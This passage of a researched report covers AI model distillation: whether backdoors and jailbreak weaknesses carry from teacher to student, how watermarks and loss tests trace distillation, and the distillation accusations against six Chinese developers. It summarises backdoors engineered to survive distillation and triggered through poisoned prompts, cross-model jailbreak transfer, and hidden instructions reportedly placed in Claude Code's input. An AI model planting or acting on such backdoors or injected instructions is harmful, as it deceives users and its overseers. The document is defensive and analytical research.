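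Refusals don't always prevent dangerous capabilities from transferring either. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that training on a safeguarded model's harmless answers can still raise a student's ability in a dangerous field.

### Do backdoors survive distillation?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of letters. Anyone who publishes an open-weight model could plant one, and developers who use that model as a teacher would see nothing unusual in its ordinary answers.

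Standard backdoors mostly disappear when the distillation prompts contain no trigger. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested six Llama 2 teachers with backdoors that made them answer harmful requests. With the trigger present, the teachers did so between 10% and 93% of the time. After distillation on a common set of harmless instructions, no student exceeded 6%, even though the students trained on the teachers' full probabilities. The student of the 93% teacher gave harmful answers to only 2% of requests.

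A good backdoor trigger is rare, because a common one would set off the hidden behaviour by accident and reveal the backdoor. A rare trigger almost never appears in the distillation data, so the student has little chance to learn what it does.

That protection fails against someone who plans for distillation. De Muri and colleagues designed a backdoor to survive it, and the trigger worked on students up to about 60% of the time. Students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers to about 10% of the same kind of request, or 20% if they had trained on mathematics. The backdoor often survived even when the students trained on a different dataset than its designers had expected. *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that a purpose-built backdoor could reach students trained on clean data.

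In both studies, the developer can read the teacher's probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues directly compared training on those probabilities with training on text. They planted backdoors that made the teachers refuse any request containing the trigger, then distilled the teachers on 3,000 harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of triggered requests that students refused, for the trigger that transferred best.

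| Student | Before distillation | After training on text | After training on full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |

Across four triggers and two kinds of data, students trained on text refused an average of 1.7% of triggered requests, slightly less than the 2.2% for untrained students. Students trained on full probabilities refused an average of 20.5%.

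A made-up example shows why text carries so little of a backdoor. Suppose planting one raises the probability that an ordinary answer opens with a refusal from one in a million to one in ten thousand. In 3,000 sampled answers, a refusal would probably never appear, and the student would then learn nothing about the increase. A student trained on the full probabilities would be exposed to the hundredfold increase at the start of every answer.

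*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the results for full probabilities. Its teachers also had a backdoor that caused refusals, and its students saw the teachers' probabilities as well as the text. When no prompt contained the trigger, almost nothing transferred in any of three model families. But the study counted only refusals that used the exact planted wording. Mansurov and colleagues' students also scored zero by that measure, because they worded their refusals differently. The two studies may therefore disagree less than they appear to.

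### When the trigger is in the data

A student can learn a backdoor from text if some of its training prompts contain the trigger, for example because the developer collected prompts from a source that an attacker could influence. Sumit and colleagues put the trigger, a rare two-letter string, in 150 of 3,000 prompts. In some runs it always came at the end of the instruction, and in others it appeared at a random place. To check whether a model was responding to that particular string, they also tested six other two-letter strings. They define selectivity as

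S = refusal rate with the trigger − average refusal rate with the other strings

A value near 1 means the model reacts only to the trigger, and a value near 0 means it treats the trigger like any other odd string. The table gives both refusal rates in percent, with the rate for the trigger first.

| Family | Trigger position | Teacher: trigger / other strings | Student: trigger / other strings |
|---|---|---|---|
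| Qwen2.5 | End | 99.5 / 99.0 | 95.0 / 43.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | End | 100.0 / 70.6 | 96.9 / 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 | End | 99.7 / 13.1 | 97.4 / 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | Random | 96.3 / 51.4 | 16.1 / 18.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | Random | 99.5 / 38.3 | 47.4 / 28.4 |
| Gemma 3 | Random | 99.9 / 14.1 | 79.2 / 25.5 |

The students' backdoors differed from their teachers'. The Qwen teacher trained with the trigger at the end refused after almost any odd string, while its student refused more selectively. With the trigger in random places, the Qwen student hardly learned the backdoor, and the Gemma student learned a less precise version of it.

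Much of the behaviour came from the prompts rather than the teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained more students without a teacher, using human-written answers to the clean prompts and the planted refusal after each triggered one. With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students scored 0.89 and 0.77 for selectivity, almost as high as the distilled students' 0.91 and 0.81. The smallest student, Qwen, did not learn the backdoor this way. It refused about 10% of triggered requests without a teacher, 62% after training on the teacher's text, and 95% after training on the teacher's probabilities as well.

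Oddly, the 62% result must be due to the teacher's harmless answers, because the triggered examples were the same in the text-only and no-teacher data. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student can fit text from a related model more easily than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few unusual examples, but they have not tested this directly. Sixty triggered prompts had almost no effect on the Qwen student, but 150 were enough.

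These results show that backdoors are hard to audit. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of an instruction also responded to it in the middle, but their students mostly did not. A tester who tried only the middle would conclude that distillation had removed the backdoor, although the student still refused over 80% of requests with the trigger at the end. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing teacher and student on the same inputs, with the trigger in several positions, and training a comparison student without the teacher. Inspecting only the suspicious data may also mislead testers. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect by themselves can create a backdoor when mixed with clean ones.

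A developer that buys a commercial model's text and writes its own prompts is therefore unlikely to pick up a backdoor by accident. The risk is greater if the teacher is an untrusted open-weight model, because the developer can train on its full output probabilities, or if the prompts come from the open web.

### Shared weaknesses to jailbreaks

A vulnerability is an unintended flaw. The same jailbreak often works on several models, possibly because they represent text in similar ways internally. A jailbreak that exploits how one model represents a prompt should also work on other models that represent the prompt similarly.

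Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. To compare two models, they recorded each one's internal activations for 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 prompts that the model represented as most similar to each. With G and G′ as the two models' lists of neighbouring pairs, the similarity is

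m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

or the number of pairs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, m is 50/150, or 0.33.

They then tried 10,329 known jailbreak prompts on every model and sampled ten answers to each. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. This correlation was never weak for very similar pairs, but it was sometimes strong for dissimilar pairs too, and sometimes weak, so similar representations can't be the only cause. The pattern was clearest among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

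Something else, such as shared training data, could still cause both the similarity and the jailbreak transfer. To test for a causal link, Angell and colleagues used distillation to make models more similar. They trained three students only on answers that teachers from other model families gave to harmless instructions. Similarity between a Qwen student and its Gemma teacher rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. In the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked well on the student became more likely to work on the teacher too.

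This experiment measured jailbreak transfer only from student to teacher. It shows that distillation makes the two models' weaknesses overlap more, but it didn't directly test whether distillation makes the student vulnerable to jailbreaks that already worked on the teacher. That seems likely, since similarity is the same in both directions. Distillation within a model family had almost no effect on similarity, perhaps because those models were already about as similar as their size allowed.

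A student's own base model is another source of weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share jailbreak vulnerabilities. The researchers used the pretrained model's internal activations to predict, with about 75% accuracy, whether a jailbreak would also work on a fine-tuned version they had not studied. A student built on an open-weight model and trained on a commercial model's outputs may therefore share weaknesses with both. Angell and colleagues recommend separate screening software, of the kind providers already run, because it does not depend on the model's own representations.

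### Factual errors and insecure code

Some of a teacher model's flaws are visible in its outputs. Students can learn tables of random digits as facts, so they should also be able to learn a teacher's wrong date or invented citation if it appears often enough. If they exaggerate common errors as they do majority opinions, a teacher that makes a mistake most of the time could produce a student that makes it nearly always.

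A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, and even wrong answers may do only limited harm, as they did in s1's training data. Insecure code is harder to catch because it often works. A login page can pass every functional test and still let an attacker read the database. A developer that keeps all code that runs correctly will therefore also keep the teacher's insecure coding patterns.

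Betley and colleagues, whose work Mansurov and colleagues review, found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can also make it misaligned on subjects unrelated to programming. This is good evidence that insecure code can do harm as training data, but it doesn't show how many of Claude's or GPT's programming flaws a rival's model repeats.

### Strength of the evidence

The table treats factual errors and insecure code as vulnerabilities.

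| Property | Does it carry over? | Strength of the evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden capabilities | Mostly not | Moderate. The experiments were well controlled, but the clearest results come from very small models with random starting weights. | The teacher must suppress the skill thoroughly. Full probabilities or related harmless answers can leak knowledge, and the student may already have the skill from its own pretraining. |
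| Backdoors | Mostly not through text from clean prompts, but sometimes through full probabilities | Fairly strong for standard backdoors and clean prompts. Results for full probabilities vary with the backdoor's design and with how researchers count success. | Transfer is more likely if training prompts contain the trigger or if someone designed the backdoor to survive distillation. |
| Vulnerabilities | Probably, in part | Moderate for jailbreaks, where the distillation test covered three pairs and ran only from student to teacher. Weak for factual errors and insecure code, where the case is mostly inference. | Jailbreaks transfer more between models with similar internal representations. Errors transfer if they appear in the training text and filters miss them. |

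## How can anyone show that a model was trained on another's outputs?

Researchers can test a student model's answers or weights for traces of a teacher's text. A good test can show that the student trained on a particular teacher's text, but not how its developer obtained it. The provider's logs can help fill that gap because they record who requested the text, how often and from where, although they don't show what the requesters did with it.

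### When a model names the wrong maker

After DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. A student model could easily learn this from ChatGPT's answers, because some of them mention the name. But many web pages also quote those answers. A model pretrained on such pages, with little later training on its own identity, may just give the most common reply to "Which AI are you?"

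The test also misses careful distillers, who can delete every answer that contains a rival's name or teach the student a new name with a few examples. A correct name is therefore hardly evidence that a model wasn't distilled, though a wrong one is a reason to investigate further.

### Similar wording

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of GPT-2, a small older model, each on the outputs of one of five open-weight models, and then tried to identify each copy's teacher. Comparing the texts directly failed. On one set of science questions, the student of Llama 8B had a higher word-similarity score with Llama 70B (0.56) than with its own teacher (0.54). Checking which candidate teacher gave the student's text the highest probability was also unreliable.

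Grammar was more useful. The team reduced sentences to sequences of parts of speech, such as adjective, noun, verb, and trained a classifier on the most common four-word patterns. It identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier trained on short word sequences did slightly worse on most tasks, at 44% to 68%. These rates are too low to support an accusation, and they apply only if the true teacher is one of the five candidates.

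### Measuring what changed in the student

Some text is easy for any model to predict, so a high probability means little without a comparison. DistillTrace, a test in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), compares the teacher's confidence in the suspect's answers with its confidence in unrelated models' answers to the same questions. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, instead compare the student with an earlier version of itself. For a candidate teacher's answer y, the score is

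score = ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y)

where ℓ is a model's average loss per token, S is the student and R is the earlier version. Suppose the student's loss is 0.6 on teacher A's answers and 0.4 on teacher B's. B looks like the better match. But if the earlier version's losses were 0.9 and 0.5, the student improved by 0.3 on A's answers and only 0.1 on B's, which points to A.

This method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students the team trained. Without the earlier version, the student's loss alone never identified the right teacher when the teacher was Qwen3-8B or gpt-oss-120b. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

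Deciding whether any of the candidates was a model's teacher is harder. Rawat and colleagues required the top candidate to beat the runner-up by a minimum margin. A margin chosen on their own students gave the right verdict for 85.5% of those students but only 53.6% of the public models. Recalibrating on other students of R1 raised accuracy on the public models to 92.9%. When the calibration data included no students of the true teacher, accuracy on the team's own students was 60.5%. When the true teacher was missing from the candidate list, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students. A provider could reduce these errors by distilling its own model a few times and calibrating on the resulting students.

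Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle, because the method never identified R1 when the team used only its final answers. A commercial provider has its own hidden traces, but a distiller who never saw them must have trained on something else. The test also needs the student's probabilities for text it did not write, which few APIs return.

### How a watermark gets into a student

A watermark is a hidden pattern in word choice that the provider adds to the teacher's text. It has an advantage over the tests above, because the provider knows exactly which pattern to look for and how often it should occur by chance. In a common method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, software does three things before each token:

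1. It combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to pick a pseudo-random part of the vocabulary, the green list. The list holds a fixed share γ of all tokens, such as a quarter.
2. It adds a fixed amount δ to the logit of every green token.
3. It draws the next token from the altered probabilities.

For the earlier prompt "Tomorrow will be", the teacher gives "sunny", "cloudy" and "wet" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If only "cloudy" is green and δ is 1, the probabilities become about 0.52, 0.40 and 0.07. The green list changes with the preceding words, so the text as a whole doesn't favour "cloudy".

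Other watermarks leave the probabilities unchanged and replace the random draw. In the simplest, the key and the preceding tokens give each token v a number R_v between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of R_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is its probability. If the numbers are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, the values are 0.37, 0.59 and almost zero, so the software picks "cloudy". Across many contexts, it still picks each token at the rate given by its probability. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a method from the same family, based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. The method works poorly on short passages, and on facts and code, where the model has few choices.

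If the watermark makes "cloudy" green after "will be", the word appears there more often in the training text than the teacher's own probabilities would produce, and the student learns to overuse it as it would learn any other habit of wording. A watermark that replaces the random draw has a similar effect, because the same key and preceding tokens always favour the same choice.

The student learns the watermark's bias only for word sequences that occur in its training data, because the green list that follows any other sequence is unrelated. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that an ordinary watermark detector was therefore ineffective on a student's text. They got a stronger signal by prompting the student with text similar to its suspected training data and scoring only tokens that followed sequences common in the teacher's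 watermarked text.

### Counting green tokens

Suppose a tester scores N tokens and finds that G of them are green. If the student has no connection with the key, G follows a binomial distribution with mean γN, and the test statistic is

z = (G − γN) / √(γ(1 − γ)N)

With γ = 0.25 and 10,000 tokens, the tester expects 2,500 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 43. If the student's text contains 2,650, z is about 3.5. The p-value, the chance of a count at least this high if the text has no connection to the key, is about 0.0003. The same share of green tokens, 26.5%, in a sample of only 1,000 would give a p-value of about 0.14. Sander and colleagues scored 600,000 tokens when they had only the student's text.

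The calculation assumes that the scored tokens are independent of the key unless training connected them. A student that repeats phrases from a watermarked prompt breaks this assumption, because it produces green tokens regardless of its training data. When Sander and colleagues scored these repeated phrases, their text-only test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never trained on watermarked text. Excluding the phrases brought the average to 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

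### How often watermark tests succeed

Sander and colleagues trained a Llama 1 model on instructions and answers from a watermarked Llama 2 model, then tested the student for traces of the watermark. They got p-values below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the training data was watermarked and they had access to the student's weights. They needed at least 10% when they had only text the student generated. Neither test required the training data.

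More recently, *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested three watermarks in reasoning traces and found that all of them, including SynthID, passed from a 14-billion-parameter teacher to a 3-billion-parameter student. The test used both the student's weights and the exact traces the student had trained on, which an investigator will rarely have.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, needed only the student's text. They computed how a separate small model's weights would change if it trained on that text, and removed the changes that text from unwatermarked models also produces. They then compared the remainder with the changes produced by teacher text under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. The p-value is

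p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / 1,000

so the lowest possible value is 0.001. The table gives the percentage of 1,200 students detected when the test allows one false alarm per 1,000 innocent models. The older test is the text-only one from 2024.

| Preceding tokens the watermark uses | New test | Older test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 29 |
| 2 | 66 | 12 |
| 3 | 45 | 1.3 |

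These students trained entirely on watermarked mathematics. When the watermark used three preceding tokens and marked 10% of the data or less, the new test did no better than chance. Detection also depends on the subject of the prompts. With a one-token watermark and a 1% false-alarm rate, the test detected every mathematics student when the prompts came from the same kind of problem set, but only 5% with coding prompts and 1% with general chat. The watermark remained detectable after reinforcement learning, but further fine-tuning on general reasoning text cut detection to 1%, so a negative result does not show that a model wasn't trained on another's outputs.

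A provider can also design the mark for distillation. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a small stand-in for the unknown student to decide how much to raise or lower each token's logit. The adjustment is proportional to

q(t) × (g(t) − L)

where q(t) is the stand-in's probability for token t, g(t) is 1 for green tokens and 0 for others, and L is the total probability of the green tokens. In the weather example, if the stand-in agrees with the teacher, this gives +0.16 for "cloudy", −0.14 for "sunny" and −0.02 for "wet". The method concentrates on likely tokens, which a student is most likely to absorb.

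On school mathematics, this gave a p-value of 0.01, down from 0.09 with an ordinary green list at the same teacher accuracy. Strong settings of either method make the teacher's answers worse, so Xu and colleagues expect providers to use them only on suspicious requests. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) extends tracing to students that receive only a teacher's scores. The scores leave a mark on both the form of the student's answers and how it solves problems.

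### Model-written text on the web

The main innocent explanation for any of these traces is that the developer trained on the teacher's outputs without querying the teacher. The public web contains a lot of chatbot-written text, so a developer who trains on web pages will train on some of it. Sander and colleagues point out that crowd workers hired to write training examples may use ChatGPT. People publish collections of model answers, like the shared ChatGPT conversations used for Vicuna. A trace can also pass through an intermediate model, if the student's teacher was itself trained on another company's outputs.

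When Rawat and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, their method ranked DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview as its most likely teachers. They consider this result highly uncertain, partly because the only earlier OpenAI model they could compare it with was the much older GPT-2 XL. R1 and QwQ may also have learned from OpenAI's o1, in which case all three models could share patterns from o1's outputs.

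A watermark makes coincidence unlikely but does not prove deliberate copying, because watermarked text can reach a student model by any route. A detection by Chang and colleagues' test suggests that watermarked text made up a large share of the fine-tuning data. Stray web pages would rarely supply that much, though a downloaded dataset could. Tests that use the student's weights detect smaller amounts, so a positive result from them is weaker evidence of deliberate copying.

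A provider could largely settle the question by watermarking the outputs it sends to suspicious accounts with a separate key, since text marked with that key would seldom appear anywhere else. Anthropic says Claude's watermark contains nothing that identifies a user or organisation, so it does not work this way.

### The Treasury's watermark claim

In a Fox Business interview that MeriTalk dates to 21 July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "we are finding watermarks of our U.S. large language models" on many Chinese models. He also raised the possibility of sanctions. *Bessent Warns Chinese AI Firms Could Face US Sanctions Over IP Theft* reports that he named no companies and gave no technical evidence.

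If Bessent meant a watermark in the technical sense, the timing limits which one it could be. Other officials that week accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. But Anthropic's text watermark can't have been in the training data for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July. Anthropic announced the watermark on 14 August, for future models, and said it would add it to older ones over the following months. Google had already used its SynthID watermark in Gemini, so a trace of that one is possible. Bessent may also have used the word loosely, for models that call themselves Claude or write like it, which would be much weaker evidence.

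Axios reports that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said that week it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT. China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the US accusations as lacking "any actual evidence" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

To confirm the claim, the government would need to name the models and the watermark, and show that the watermark was in use before the developers collected their data. It would also need to publish the number of tokens scored, the p-values, and the results for decoy keys and for models that could not have seen the watermarked text. An independent laboratory could then repeat the test with the key, which the provider could share in confidence. Even a confirmed watermark would not show how the text reached the developer.

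### What the provider's logs can establish

Rawat and colleagues note that providers currently rely mostly on their own records, such as request metadata and links between IP addresses. Account details can connect requests to a person or an institution. If dozens of accounts share a payment card, one customer probably controls them. Accounts that start, stop and change subject together are probably running the same program. A sudden move to a new model within hours of its release suggests that someone wants the latest outputs. Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning thousands of times look more like data collection than ordinary use.

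Proxy services make it harder to link accounts to the developer suspected of distillation. A reseller may pool many customers behind the same accounts and payment methods, so the records may lead to the reseller instead of the developer. Evidence from inside the developer can then show who obtained the outputs. Just Security cites a disclosure by OpenAI that DeepSeek employees wrote code to obtain outputs for distillation and used third-party routers to get around access restrictions.

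The provider's logs are still stronger evidence of collection than of training. They record each request and reply, but not what the developer then did with the replies on its own computers. The developer might have used them to compare models, trained an experimental model it never released, or thrown them away. Proof that the replies went into a particular model would normally have to come from the developer's training records, its staff or tests of the model. Outsiders also cannot check the logs, and the company that holds them competes with the accused developer.

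If the provider has kept the replies it sent to suspected accounts, it can run a much more powerful test by testing the student on that exact text. Sander and colleagues found that this made a watermark detectable when only 1% of the training data carried it, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰ using the student's weights and below 10⁻¹⁰ using only its text. With the weights and the exact text, they could detect training even without a watermark. If the student fitted the replies sent to those accounts much better than similar replies the provider never sent to anyone, the difference would be hard to explain by training on text from the web.

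## Who is accused of distilling frontier models, and on what evidence?

US officials and AI companies accuse six Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The accusers have published counts of requests and lists of the models targeted, but not the logs or intelligence behind them. Papers and patents from China independently show that researchers and companies there train on American models' outputs, mostly to improve smaller models. How much the leading Chinese models gained from the practice is still disputed.

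### The first accusations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI soon said it suspected the company of training on its models' outputs. According to Just Security, Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, had noticed activity in 2024 that it thought might be DeepSeek collecting OpenAI's data. Just Security also reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. Neither Microsoft nor Sacks published the evidence behind these statements.

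OpenAI went further in a February 2026 memo to the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accusing Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models. Yusuf Mahmood quotes the accusation in his written testimony for the committee's April 2026 hearing. OpenAI has also reported that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs through third-party routers. If so, DeepSeek's staff were gathering training data on purpose, but this doesn't show that the data was used to train R1.

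Google reported about 100,000 queries to Gemini that it considered an attempt at distillation. Mahmood says that Google and Elon Musk's xAI have also accused Chinese companies of distillation.

In supplementary material to the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek wrote that it had not deliberately used text from OpenAI's models in pretraining, but that some of the web pages it collected contained such text. That would explain why a model sometimes calls itself ChatGPT, but not why employees would write software to collect model outputs, as OpenAI says they did.

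### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic published the first detailed figures in February 2026. It said three developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | Skills sought | How Anthropic identified the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe replies | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
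| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic then released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such a fast, coordinated move across many accounts suggests a central operator, although ordinary customers also switch to new models.

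In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators, attributing more than 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic said the operators used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. They mainly sought skills in software engineering and agentic reasoning, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

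That comes to about 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 per account. A busy programmer could send that many, so few of these accounts would have stood out on their own. Anthropic's case therefore depends on having linked the accounts correctly, and outsiders can't check those links.

Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the totals either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, calls them "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts". Its headline total of 44.8 million is the sum of the two rounded figures, 16 million and 28.8 million. Adding the four developers' separate minimums gives 45.35 million.

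### How requests reach the provider

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Developers in China can still get access through proxy services, which buy or create accounts, pass customers' requests to the provider and return the replies. US agencies call these services "transfer stations". When the provider closes one account, the service moves the traffic to another. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

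Anthropic says the network mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. SCSP warns that using a relay does not prove that a customer is distilling.

Even a developer's own staff may send requests for purposes other than distillation. The US agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and review its internal software. Such use may break Anthropic's rules, but it isn't distillation unless MiniMax also trained on the replies. A count of exchanges could include both kinds of use, and Anthropic has not published a breakdown.

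### What the counts say about training

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a student model learned. The s1 team greatly improved a model's mathematics with 1,000 reasoning traces, while DeepSeek trained its R1 students on 800,000 samples. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude, the smallest of Anthropic's four counts, would therefore teach a student a lot if well chosen. But some asked Claude only to grade answers, which gives the student no text to imitate.

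Even the Alibaba total is small compared with the data used for pretraining. If the average reply had 2,000 tokens, 28.8 million exchanges would yield about 58 billion tokens, or about 3% of the 2 trillion tokens Google used to pretrain Gemma-2-2B, a very small model. Distilled text on this scale could not replace pretraining, but it could supply much of a model's post-training data.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

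In April 2026 the US government also made the accusation. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote to federal agencies about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a diplomatic cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

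In July Kratsios specifically accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) quotes a post in which he said Moonshot had developed a special platform to distill US models on a large scale.

Moonshot had little time to do this. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and K3 came out on 16 July. On 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted Fable, fearing that military intelligence in China and elsewhere might use it, and Anthropic disabled the model worldwide in response. Fable was back on sale by September, but any collection for K3's first release must have happened in the few days before the shutdown or between the model's return and mid-July.

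A few days could have been enough to collect a useful dataset. At the average rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, three days would yield about 1.9 million exchanges. Moonshot would then have had about a month to train on them, which is tight but possible for a late stage of post-training.

Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that AI researchers criticised the lack of evidence for the charge, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The criticism about evidence is fair, because Kratsios's public statement contained nothing outsiders could test. K3's innovations are a weaker defence, since a company can design an original model and still train it partly on a rival's answers.

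### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued the most detailed official accusation so far, a joint advisory on *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They say the six developers have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024. The table summarises their claims. Its last row also draws on SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

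| Developer | Period | Models targeted | Model improved | Skills sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Four Claude, two Gemini and five GPT models, and Grok 4 | R1 and V3 | Reasoning, legal work, writing, agentic functions, answering questions |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K2 and K3 | Software engineering, mathematics, reinforcement learning |
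| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Qwen | Software engineering, customer service, creating images and characters |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code and several Claude and Gemini models | M2 | Reasoning traces, software engineering, reinforcement learning |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models and several from the GPT-5 series | Step 4 | Coding and agentic functions |
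| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Not named | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies also describe how the developers organised the work. StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and spread sessions across them. Some developers ran central systems that chose a route for each request by price, removed identifying metadata and switched to another route when a provider blocked one. They also checked the quality of replies for signs that a provider was tampering with them. MiniMax hid instructions in Claude Code's input telling it that it was a MiniMax product.

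A provider's logs would not normally show a customer's routing software or quality checks, so the agencies probably had other sources too. But parts of their account match what Anthropic had already published, including MiniMax's switch to a new model within 24 hours and the use of prompts to get Claude to narrate the reasoning behind a finished answer. The advisory may not independently confirm those points.

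Some of the agencies' claims about DeepSeek conflict with model release dates. The agencies say it distilled GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the first two came out in August 2025 and the third in September. They also say this data helped train R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, when only the GPT-4 models on the list were available. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may mean those later versions, but their mid-2025 end date would still be before GPT-5 and the two Claude models came out.

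Moonshot's list of teacher models includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that the company could have run on its own computers without fake accounts or proxies. A company with a long list of teachers therefore hasn't necessarily committed an equally serious violation with each one.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of distilled data. They give no estimate of that cost, and SecureWorld notes that they offer no independent accounting. The outputs could have cost little. If replies averaged 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost about $4,500, not counting the prompts, at the $15 per million tokens Anthropic charged for text from its Sonnet models in 2025. Distilled data would add much to the $5.6 million only if DeepSeek bought far more of it elsewhere, or if the agencies are counting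 part of what American companies spent on developing the teacher models.

The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that this is an inference and a much weaker claim than that the government directed the campaigns.

### What Chinese documents show

The best public evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own writing. In November 2026, Reuters reported on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to AsiaOne, which carried the report, they show that distillation from US models has spread from academic experiments into industry, where companies have built software to automate the process and specialist workers prepare the data.

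One of the examples comes from Alibaba, which is among the six accused developers. In an April 2025 paper, its researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. The paper is Alibaba's own account of training on a US competitor's outputs, but it does not confirm Anthropic's separate charge, which concerns Claude, a different period and far more data.

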